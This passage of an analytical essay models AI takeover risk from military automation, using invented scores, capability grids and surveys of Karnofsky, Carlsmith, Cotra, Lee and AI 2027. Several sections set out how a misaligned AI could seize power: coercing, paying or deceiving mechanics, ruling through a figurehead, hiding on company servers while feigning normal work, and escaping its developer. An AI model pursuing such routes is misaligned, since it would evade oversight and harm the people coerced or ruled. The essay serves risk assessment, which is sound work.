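| Culture | The Army kept pairing helicopters with an ageing drone until 2025 | Speed of adoption only |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator, a programme meant to field thousands of drones, had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline | Speed only |
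| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Speed only |
| Industry | Drone makers depend on Chinese parts | Limits an AI that needs new weapons |
| Testing | An uncrewed helicopter first flew about a year after its 2012 contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Mostly speed, though tests might expose a misaligned or insecure system |
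| Fielding and training | Drone pilots in Ukraine need about three months to become minimally effective; catapults keep breaking | Training affects speed; upkeep limits an AI |
| Oversight | Attacks need human clearance | Limits an AI as long as the clearance is genuine |

Steckler calls the seventh barrier "integration", but means fitting new technology into units, not connecting the force through one network.

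Steckler expects political obstacles to be among the first to fall in a total war against an equal opponent. Bureaucracy would speed up at the same time, and military culture would give way after some early resistance. These are the three barriers that affect only speed. Shortages of parts, the hardest technical problems and the difficulty of fielding new systems on a large scale would remain, and most of these would hinder an AI too. Counting all eight barriers as protection would therefore exaggerate how safe a country is, since a single war could remove three of them at once.

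Testing and oversight are more worrying because they could hinder an AI, but governments can weaken them by order. In May 2025, a Pentagon memorandum cut the staff of the department's testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. War on the Rocks describes a mandate to deploy AI models within 30 days, which leaves less time to evaluate them, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that reinforced an "adopt now" approach. Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Most of those systems are cheap and have human pilots, so failures do little harm. Testing a highly autonomous weapon that quickly would be much riskier.

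Software also gets past the barriers much faster than hardware. The Pentagon's generative AI platform went from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Army, by contrast, took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Many of the platform's users rely on it for routine office work, so the figure doesn't show that AI controls any weapons. But if software keeps spreading faster than machines that can load and repair things, control released and integration could rise years before sustainment. Real armies would then look more like Force A than Force B, and the choice of combining rule would matter a great deal.

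### When people do the missing work

Under the minimum rule, Force A cannot score above 0.1 while people do nine tenths of its fuelling and repair. This limit is reasonable only if those people would stop working for an AI, and they might not, for several reasons.

Some people might work for an AI for money. A drone maker in Kyiv told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, so 1,000 workers would cost $500,000 a month, which an AI with access to a large company's accounts could afford. Others might not know whom they were working for, because a mechanic who gets repair orders from a computer may have no way to tell who sent them. People can also be forced to work, and Steckler reports that Russia has coerced young African women into assembling drones. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that wants a world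 without humans needs independent robots, but one that is willing to enslave people could rule without them.

An analyst can add this to the scores. Let h be the share of the remaining human work that an AI could get people to do. A score of x then becomes

x + h × (1 − x).

Suppose, using invented figures, that h is 0.5 for production and sustainment and zero for the other three measures. The values differ because people are more likely to notice something is wrong when they have to attack their own government than when they have to repair an engine.

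| | Autonomy | Control released | Production | Sustainment | Integration | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Force B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Force A has gone from far behind Force B to slightly ahead, under the rule least favorable to it. It overtakes Force B once h exceeds about 0.44. Force B's minimum doesn't change, because human help with supply doesn't affect its soldiers, officers or separate commands.

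The history of human dictators suggests that h could be high, because they have always needed other people to fuel and repair their weapons, and many have still stayed in power for decades. Staying in power might be harder for an AI, since a population that knew a machine was in charge might resist it more than it would resist a general. It might also be easier, if the AI ruled through a human figurehead and most people never found out.

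The three methods would also last for different lengths of time. Deception could work well in the first few days and fail once the news spread. Pay works only as long as people trust the money. Coercion can last for years, but it requires guards, and guarding thousands of mechanics would occupy part of the force that those mechanics maintain.

A low sustainment score is therefore a weaker safeguard than the minimum rule implies. It still has some value because workers who have been deceived or coerced can slow down, sabotage the machines or tell others what is happening, which robots would not do. One way to allow for human help is to choose a higher r, such as the one that gives the geometric mean. Estimating h explicitly is better, because a historian or a union official can dispute an estimate of how many mechanics would keep working but probably has no view about r.

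### Two recent indices that multiply

Multiplying scores is a common way to express that something requires several conditions at once. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten measures of an AI system, including autonomy, planning and memory, into a weighted geometric mean. A zero on any measure makes the index zero.

The formula also gives a shortcut for finding the bottleneck. For a very small improvement, the index rises in proportion to

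weight × index / score.

For Force A, this is 0.2 × 0.38 / 0.1 = 0.76 for sustainment and 0.2 × 0.38 / 0.8 = 0.095 for autonomy, so a tiny increase in sustainment adds eight times as much as the same increase in autonomy. The shortcut overstates the effect of larger increases. It predicts that raising sustainment by 0.1 would add 0.076, but the actual gain is 0.056, because each increase adds less as sustainment rises.

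One of Chojecki's ten measures, embodiment, is how well a robot acts in the physical world. The measures are multiplied together, so a program with no body would score zero overall, however capable it was. Chojecki avoids this by giving embodiment a weight of zero for software, which removes it from the calculation. An analyst studying a quick seizure should also give production a weight of zero, meaning that factories don't matter for the seizure. A score of zero would mean that the seizure is impossible without automated factories.

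Chojecki decides what level of autonomy a system has reached by using the index and, for each level, separate thresholds on individual measures. A system that falls short on planning therefore cannot make up for it with an excellent memory. This is close to the minimum rule, except that each measure can have its own threshold. A similar test for armies would need someone to decide how much automated repair is enough, which is as hard as choosing r.

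Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, use a plain product to score AI models:

loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring.

Each model's score is the product of three factors, each an average of several parts. The scores run from 0.06 to 0.17, which the study describes as "below a substantial level". But multiplying fractions below 1 gives a number smaller than any of them. Three factors of 0.55 each produce about 0.17, so a model slightly more than halfway up the scale on all three would get the highest of these scores. Taking the cube root, which turns the product into a geometric mean, changes the range to about 0.39 to 0.55 without changing the order of the models.

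The scores correlate at 0.84 with how often the models failed in simulations. This is encouraging for the three factors but weak evidence for multiplying them. Huang and colleagues report no comparison with an average or a minimum in their main results, and either might have done as well. The simulations also counted a failure only if a model both achieved a harmful aim and escaped detection, which favours a rule that requires several conditions at once.

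When an analyst averages the measures within each factor and then multiplies the factors, a strong measure can make up for a weak one in the same factor but not for a weak factor, so the grouping matters. Suppose the analyst averages autonomy, control released and integration into a "fighting" factor and the other two measures into a "supply" factor. Force A gets 0.73 × 0.15 = 0.11 and Force B gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If Force A's sustainment fell to zero, it would still get 0.73 × 0.10 = 0.07, whereas multiplying all five scores would give zero. The analyst is in effect assuming that factories can partly replace mechanics, which is plausible for disposable drones but not for fighter jets.

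Any rule that emphasizes low scores also magnifies errors in them. With the earlier ranges for Force A's secret production and sustainment scores, the geometric mean runs from 0.29 to 0.60, twice as wide as the range for the average. If production and sustainment are the bottleneck, an analyst who wants a narrower range needs better information about factories and repair depots. A more precise count of drones would hardly help.

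## Stating how capable the AI is assumed to be

The danger from a given degree of automation depends on the AI's capabilities as well as on the force. A shortage of repair robots might protect Force A from an AI that can only send orders to drones, but it would help less against an AI that could persuade thousands of mechanics to work for it.

A landmine, to take an extreme example, would score 1 on both autonomy and control released, because it detonates without a human choosing the moment or approving the strike. But a minefield could not overthrow a government, because mines cannot plan. An army run entirely by simple software could cause terrible accidents, but it would pose no more risk of AI takeover than a minefield does.

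### One army, three levels of AI

The table shows the chance that an AI succeeds if it attempts a takeover. All the figures are invented. A low-capability AI can steer a drone or write a program but loses track of long plans. A medium-capability AI matches skilled people at any work they could do from a computer. A high-capability AI is far better than any person at planning, hacking and persuasion.

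| | Low capability | Middle capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 0 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Much automation | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Difference | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| Ratio | Undefined | 20 | 2 |

Automation adds the most percentage points to the chance of success at high capability, where the increase is 30 points. The largest relative increase is at medium capability, where automation makes success 20 times as likely. At low capability the ratio is undefined because the chance without automation is zero, and the chance remains tiny with automation.

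If attempts are equally likely at every capability level, the differences are the better guide to when limits on automation would prevent the most takeovers. The ratios are better for telling dangerous forces from safe ones. A middle-level AI's attempt would almost certainly fail with the less automated force but would succeed a fifth of the time with the more automated one. With a high-capability AI, both forces are dangerous.

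Military automation also lowers the AI capability at which takeover risk exceeds a given limit. Suppose a government will not accept a chance above 0.1 that a takeover attempt succeeds. The chance passes that limit between middle and high capability if the army has little automation, and between low and middle capability if the army is highly automated.

People who disagree about whether military data are useful may have different columns of this table in mind.

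### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes argues that AI of roughly human ability would be capable enough to overthrow people. Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems might want to do so. He assumes a system that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running one copy, so its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

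That number of copies is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky expects the copies to acquire a "headquarters", meaning property where they could work without risk of shutdown. They might recruit or threaten people to rent it for them, or they might stay on a company's servers and pretend to be doing their normal jobs. If AI systems already operated large numbers of drones, defending a headquarters could be fairly easy, but Karnofsky doesn't think the danger depends on that.

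On this view, the five measures track a faster way for the AI to gather a force. A low score would mean that the AI needed longer to gather one, and an analyst might learn more by counting AI chips and finding out who can switch them off.

The comparison with the US military overstates what the AI copies could do, because the copies, unlike soldiers, can't do physical work. Hundreds of millions of them working remotely could design excellent drones and hack many computers, but people or other machines would have to build and load the drones. Karnofsky's argument is therefore stronger for planning, hacking and making money than for holding territory.

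### When winning is easy

A more capable AI might not need numbers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this case in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024). He finds the classic assumption, that such an AI could win easily by many routes, in the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

An AI assumed to be almost certain to succeed at a takeover has little reason to worry about failing. If its training has given it a strong aversion to lying, it can look for a method that doesn't involve what it counts as lying. It also needs only a slight preference for being in charge to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has.

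The example stops working once takeover becomes a little harder. Carlsmith writes that the plan would be less appealing if it had even a 1 percent chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed. An AI with only a few routes to takeover would also find it harder to avoid actions it was averse to.

If the classic assumption is right, data about armies are nearly useless for estimating the chance of success, because both figures in the high-capability column would be close to 1 and automation could hardly raise them. If the assumption is wrong, automation makes success more likely and can open a route that the AI would otherwise lack. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to deceiving people might be unable to win over human soldiers but could still send orders to machines.

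### Ability and readiness to try

Capability is what an AI could do, while propensity is how inclined it is to attempt a takeover. A very capable AI might never attempt one, and an attempt by a weak AI might fail.

Carlsmith compares the AI's best plan for taking over with the best thing it could do instead. The choice depends on how much the AI values the alternative, how much it values being in control, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. A simple version combines the value of control and the dislike of the methods into one number, S, for success. Let F be the value of failure, B the value of the best alternative, and p the AI's estimate of its chance of success. An AI that weighs its options by their average value attempts a takeover if

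p × S + (1 − p) × F > B,

which, if S is greater than F, is the same as

p > (B − F) / (S − F).

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 100, F is 0 and B is 50. The AI then attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.5. At high capability, automating the army raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.6, so the AI now attempts a takeover. The chance of takeover therefore rises from 0 to 0.6, rather than doubling as one would infer from the table alone. At middle capability, automation raises the chance of success 20-fold, from 0.01 to 0.2, but the AI still doesn't try, so the chance of takeover stays at 0.

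If the alternative is worth only 10, the AI will attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 0.1. The AI now switches from not trying to trying at middle capability, and a high-capability AI tries whether or not the army has automated.

A low chance of success does not reliably deter an AI that expects people to replace it, because the AI could have little to lose. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, discusses an AI that cannot pass its goals on to its successor. It might try to escape from its developer even if the odds were poor, because it would also lose by staying.

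In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes between shaping what an AI wants and limiting what it can do. Separate networks and genuine human approval do the latter. They can help even if takeover remains possible, provided they leave the AI better off behaving well. Carlsmith points out that crime prevention does both, by making theft difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

Some critics doubt that AI would seek power more than they doubt that it could take over. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out five challenges to mathematical results that other researchers have used to argue that AI would seek power. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's 2024 essay made the more practical objection that war is costly and risky, so an AI might get more of what it wants by selling its labour and growing rich legally. Another reader replied that AI could also take over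 by lawful or peaceful means, which nobody would detect by counting drones.

An analyst could accept these doubts and still agree with every figure in the table, because the figures assume that the AI attempts a takeover. Evidence about what an AI wants has to come from studying AI systems themselves, for example by testing whether they deceive their users when they have something to gain.

### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

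Even a highly capable AI needs power stations, chips and spare parts. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, about when AI could keep itself running and growing if every person died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years.

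Lee's caution comes partly from watching simpler machines spread slowly. Six years earlier, Lee saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since, but they are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots are harder, because they need to handle objects delicately and keep working for years. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would not be worth using. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots.

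Knowledge is another obstacle. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is not in the books. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on such work, and that a more intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Cotra also thinks robots are limited mainly by their brains, which would improve along with AI.

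If Lee is right, production and sustainment are the most valuable of the five measures, because they would limit even a very capable AI and would change slowly enough to track with an annual survey.

But an AI might use people instead of replacing them, as with Force A's mechanics. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society at least a decade before robots could replace people, by instructing people who wear cameras and earpieces, but hopes that they would refuse. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. An analyst estimating how far physical limits protect a government should therefore track the number of people an AI needs as well as the number of robots.

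### Cotra's milestones for machines that work alone

Cotra has proposed definitions that make such progress easier to measure. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) uses "self-sufficient" for AI systems that could keep going without people. A later post on Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), sets out milestones along the way, three for AI research and the same three for AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI.

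| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | If all the people left, machines could still produce something |
| Parity | Losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left |

Farming has not even reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters do much of the work, but if every farmer stopped working, nothing would be harvested. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner only slows a computer down.

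Like the drone factory in the earlier example, a repair depot where machines do 90 percent of the work might still repair nothing without its staff. An army could test this by sending the staff home for a week and measuring how much the depot still repairs. An analyst would learn more about takeover risk from this test than from the 90 percent figure, because the test would show what an AI could do if the people refused to help.

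Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it already had. Parity could follow a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. By then, AI could learn physical skills from far less data than it needs today, and progress in production would depend mainly on deploying AI widely enough and building enough machines for it to operate.

Cotra writes that at production supremacy, every country would rely wholly on an automated military and AI could trivially take over if it wanted to. Every country would then score near the top on the five measures, making them of little use for comparing countries. The measures could be much more informative in the years before that. Cotra's claim about militaries also assumes that governments have bought the machines, which Steckler expects to take a long time.

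### Robots and weapons in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed takeover scenario. In its "race" ending, humans lose control of AI before the robot army is built. A fictional American company develops Agent-5, which secretly serves the misaligned AI that designed it.

| Date in the scenario | Robots and weapons |
|---|---|
| December 2027 | Military leaders consult Agent-5, but the robot factories do not yet exist |
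| 2028 | Commanders accept taking humans out of the loop; by the end of the year, special economic zones make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The United States and China have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones to hunt them, and new missiles and interceptors |
| 2030 | The AI kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors |

In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 could have attempted an open coup then, but people might still have switched it off. Instead, it gained influence through good advice, lobbying and traded favours, and later persuaded American commanders that China was building terrifying weapons.

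An analyst who scored the five measures that December would have done so before the robot build-up began. The scores would have risen sharply in 2028, too late to be a warning. The scenario is fiction and cannot show that events would happen in this order. But it is a useful test of an index, because an AI that gains control through a country's leaders can automate the army afterwards.

When AXRP asked why the AI then waited until 2030, Lifland still put the point of no return in late 2027. The AI waited mainly because it wanted to be extremely confident that its industrial base could run without people. Lifland conceded that this was a slightly odd combination, since the AI was sure that humans would not take back control but unsure that it could manage without them. The writers had not thought much about the exact timing.

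Lifland now thinks a close race between several AI companies is more likely than one company pulling far ahead, which could make it easier for their AI systems to check one another. Lifland also now puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 percent, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources.

The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work had moved from 2028 to about 2030. Then, in April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", from late 2029 to mid 2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. By August, AI progress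 was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The same group has since written a more hopeful scenario, in which the United States and China negotiate a slowdown. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports that even in this scenario, only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. In these scenarios, an extremely automated economy is compatible with both disaster and survival.

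### Automation as a symptom

More capable AI leads to more automation because it makes machines useful for more jobs, as in Cotra's account. In *AI 2027*, the AI also argues for its own deployment. Greater capability therefore raises takeover risk directly, by making the AI a better planner and hacker, and indirectly, by giving it more machines to use.

When automation and AI capability rise together, it is easy to attribute too much of the risk to automation. Suppose armies have little automation when AI capability is low and a lot when it is high. In the invented table, the chance of a successful takeover rises from 0 to 0.6. If the armies removed their automation, the chance would fall only to 0.3, because the AI would still be highly capable.

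A high automation score can also be a symptom, meaning evidence that capable AI exists. Suppose an analyst thinks low, middle and high capability equally likely. Armies have a 0.1 chance of being heavily automated if capability is low, 0.5 if it is middle and 0.9 if it is high. If the analyst learns that they are heavily automated, the probability of high capability rises from one third to

0.9 / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.6.

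The next table uses these invented figures to compare learning how automated an army is with changing it.

| | Average chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| The analyst learns that automation is high | 0.43 |
| The analyst learns that automation is low | 0.02 |
| Governments impose high automation, whatever the AI's capability | 0.27 |
| Governments impose low automation, whatever the AI's capability | 0.10 |

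Learning that automation is high rather than low changes the estimate of takeover risk by 0.40, but changing the automation itself changes the risk by only 0.17. The remaining 0.23 arises because the level of automation is also evidence about the AI. A politician who took 0.40 as the benefit of an arms treaty would expect more than twice the reduction in risk that the treaty could achieve.

An analyst can solve this by estimating capability from tests of AI systems and then comparing degrees of automation within the grid's column for that capability. Once the analyst knows the column, the army's degree of automation gives no further information about capability in this example. Raising the capability estimate because armies are buying autonomous weapons, and again because of the technical progress that made those weapons possible, counts the same evidence twice.

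The link between AI capability and military automation can vary. A cheap drone can follow a target without being able to plan anything, so an army could become highly automated using fairly weak AI. Slow procurement could leave armies full of crewed vehicles years after much better AI exists. Automation could also increase AI capability, because automated chip factories could supply the computing power for more copies of an AI. An analyst who treats capability and automation as independent will probably give too much weight to cases where one is high and the other is low, but ruling those cases out would also be a mistake.

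### What to report with an estimate

An estimate of the danger from an army's automation should state how capable it assumes AI to be and give evidence that current systems are above or below that level. It should also list the findings that would change how capable AI must be for the army's automation to become dangerous.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is too vague a term for stating how capable the AI is assumed to be. Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence mentions a dispute over whether Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra has also found that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. A list of things the AI can do is better. Lifland's definition of superintelligence shows how specific a definition can be. It requires the AI to exceed the best human by twice as much as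 the best human exceeds the median one.

The evidence should have a date and a margin of error. The August update from the AI Futures Project relies most on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers at leading AI companies work because of AI. Kokotajlo estimated that it was 2 and that it would be about 20 for the Automated Coder. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. If it doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo also estimated, that would take about 21 months, until around May 2028.

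The starting uplift is uncertain. A study by the evaluation group METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April gave an average of 4, though staff may have overestimated. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and 4 moves it to about September 2027.

Coding skill is also only part of what a takeover would require. A general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show whether an AI could break into a guarded military network, hide a plan for months or direct thousands of people either. Tests of those abilities would be better evidence. They should cover models that companies use internally but have not released, because *AI 2027* describes gaps of several months between internal use and release.

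Developments outside the army can change the danger level, meaning the level of AI at which an army becomes dangerous. Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if humanoid robots became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands remained poor. Cotra wants to see figures on robot hands, robot production and the share of work done by machines in chip factories and power plants. Progress on any of these would lower the danger level, while better security on military networks would raise it.

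For a heavily automated force, with the invented 0.2 from the grid, a report could read:

We estimate a 20 percent chance that a takeover attempt would succeed, assuming AI that matches skilled people at all computer work. In August 2026, estimates of how much AI sped up coding ranged from 1.04 to 4 times, compared with about 20 times for full automation. We have no comparable test for attacks on military networks. We would raise the estimate if a repair depot kept working for a week without staff, and lower it if the force split its drones between networks so that no single system could reach them all.

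## Turning the scores into a probability

A 20 percent chance that an attempt would succeed is one of three estimates needed to calculate the probability of takeover. An analyst also has to estimate the chance that AI reaches the assumed capability within the period that matters and the chance that a capable AI tries to take over, and then combine all three.

### Why a score of 0.6 is not a 60 percent chance

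An index and a probability are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1. If a forecaster gives many events a 60 percent chance, about six in ten of them should happen. An index score of 0.6 implies no such frequency, so if ten armies each had that score, it would not follow that AI was going to take over any of them.

An index also depends on choices that have no effect on the danger. Squaring each measure before averaging changes Force A's score from 0.50 to 0.33, and both versions are legitimate indexes. If the two numbers were probabilities of the same event, at least one would be wrong. An index also leaves out how capable AI is, so an army's score could stay the same while the danger grew.

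### Adding up over levels of capability

Since nobody knows how capable AI will become, the estimate has to cover several possibilities:

P(takeover) = sum over levels of P(level) × P(attempt given level) × P(success given level and automation).

P(level) is the chance that the given level is the highest capability AI reaches in the period, so the chances for all the levels add up to 1. "Success" includes keeping control afterwards. The table shows the sum for a heavily automated army, using the success grid from the discussion of capability. All the figures are invented.

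| | Low capability | Middle capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI reaches this level and no higher | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Chance of an attempt | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the attempt succeeds | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.0001 | 0.0070 | 0.0180 |

The products add up to 0.0251, or about 2.5 percent. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the high capability level, although the analyst gives that level only a 15 percent chance.

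The next table repeats the calculation for an army with little automation, and for a second analyst who expects AI to stay much weaker.

| Beliefs about capability (low, middle, high) | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.07% | 0.32% |
| 0.5, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.94% | 2.5% |

Automating the army multiplies the risk by about 4.6 in the top row and 2.7 in the bottom row. Moving from the top row to the bottom row multiplies it by about 14 when there is little automation and 8 when there is a lot. In this example, the estimate depends more on the analyst's beliefs about AI than on how much the army automates.

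Other inputs could reverse this. Suppose two analysts both give middle capability a 0.85 chance, but one gives 0.10 to low and 0.05 to high, while the other gives 0.05 to low and 0.10 to high. Their estimates of takeover risk are 0.39 and 0.69 percent with little military automation, and 2.3 and 2.9 percent with a lot. Going from little automation to a lot multiplies each estimate by four to six, while swapping one analyst's beliefs for the other's changes it by less than a factor of two. Military data are therefore most useful to people who already roughly agree about AI.

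The sum also leaves out the possibility that automation makes an AI more likely to attempt a takeover. If automation raised the chance of an attempt by a highly capable AI from 0.2 to 0.4, the 2.5 percent would rise to 4.3 percent.

Researchers can work on the success term without settling the others. Stix and colleagues do this for loss of control. They think AI capabilities and inclinations are too poorly understood to focus on, so they look at where a system is deployed, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. For an army, these factors are close to integration and control released.

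### A six-step method from cybersecurity

The success figures in the grid are made up, and a real estimate needs a procedure for producing such figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed it for cyberattacks by people using AI, and believe it could also cover loss of control.

The method begins with a choice of scenarios. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios. They kept those that were plausible or had happened often, and in which AI would make attackers more skilled, faster or able to do something new. The three routes to decisive force can serve as scenarios for takeover, but there is no record of past takeovers to show which deserves the most attention. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours familiar kinds of attack.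 They justify this by saying that they look only 12 months ahead, but that reason doesn't apply to an estimate for the next decade.

The second step is decomposition, which breaks each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. For a cyberattack, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each stage, and the damage if the attack succeeds. The stages carry over well to a takeover, since they correspond to the conditions in a fault tree. The number of attempts doesn't carry over well, because a criminal gang that fails against one company can try another, whereas a failed takeover might lead governments to disconnect their weapons, which would change the odds of every later attempt.

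The next step is to estimate a baseline, which is the risk without AI. Cybersecurity has incident reports, case studies, and experts who know them well. To test this knowledge, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three.

Loss of control has no such baseline, as the method's designers acknowledge, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of. An analyst could instead compare a heavily automated army with a lightly automated one facing the same AI, as the grid does. The comparison is useful, but both sides of it are estimates. Records of human coups might help estimate a few conditions, such as how often soldiers obey an unlawful order to stand down.

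### Key risk indicators

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, measurable stand-ins for the level of risk. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. They want benchmarks that are relevant to the scenario, that other researchers trust, and that the best models still partly fail, because researchers can't use a test that every model passes to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

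An estimate of takeover risk needs both tests of AI systems, which help estimate P(level), and the five measures, which help estimate P(success). Indicators for armies, like those for AI systems, must still distinguish between cases.

Companies are supposed to pair these indicators with key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the pair as an if-then rule. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, a control indicator must reach a matching one. An army's rule might be that once machines do half of all sustainment, no single network may reach more than a fifth of the force. These numbers are invented, and justifying real ones would take a risk model and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. AI companies have made little progress on that decision. Stelling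 and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and all of them got less than 25 percent for defining their risk tolerance.

### From an indicator to a chance of success

The fifth step connects the indicators to the probabilities. Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine an AI that can solve a certain task and any easier one, but usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with that AI would be to get through a given stage of an attack. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

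We can ask the same question about armies. Suppose a middle-capability AI has seized a drone force, and experts estimate the chance that the force is still fighting after 30 days. Their estimates, which are again invented, depend on the hardest job that machines can do without people present.

| Hardest job that machines can do alone | Chance that the force is still fighting after 30 days |
|---|---|
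| None | 0.05 |
| Recharging small drones | 0.10 |
| Rearming small drones | 0.40 |
| Repairing broken launchers | 0.55 |
| Overhauling engines | 0.60 |

An average would hide the large jump at rearming. But the ladder relies on the assumption that machines able to do a hard job can also do the easier ones, which may not be true of robots. For example, a robot arm might be able to overhaul engines in a clean workshop but not load a drone in a muddy field.

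The estimate then goes into the conditions for taking the existing arsenal. Suppose the chance that machines can do enough of the fighting is 0.6. If they can, the chance that the AI can reach them is 0.75, and if it reaches them, the chance that they act without a person's approval is 0.8. For a force whose machines can repair launchers, and with no other route open, the chance of success is

0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.55 ≈ 0.20,

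the grid's figure for middle capability and much automation. If the machines could only recharge drones, it would be about 0.04.

Putting 0.04 into the earlier sum lowers the 2.5 percent only to 1.9 percent, as long as the high-capability figure stays the same.

One cyber model can take specialists up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as simulated experts. The language models' estimates rose with the difficulty of the task, as they should, and closely followed those of one of two human groups. It is much less clear whether language models would be good at estimating takeover risk.

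### Running the simulation

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input from the range the experts gave, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. This gives a spread of results instead of a single number, which allows statements such as "we are 90 percent confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion."

Each draw uses one expert's answers rather than an average across experts, because the two methods give different results. Suppose one expert gives two steps of a takeover a 0.8 chance each, and another gives both steps 0.2. Averaging the experts first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying each expert's own answers and then averaging gives (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34. The higher figure is right for an analyst who thinks either expert might be correct about both steps, because an expert who is right about how easily armies lose control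 at one step is probably right about it at the other.

The simulation can't add information that the experts left out. Murray and colleagues warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, so the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. They recommend modelling those risks separately, and AI takeover is one of them.

### Known weaknesses of risk models

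In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list problems with current models, including the six-step method. Some of these problems are much worse for takeover than for cybercrime.

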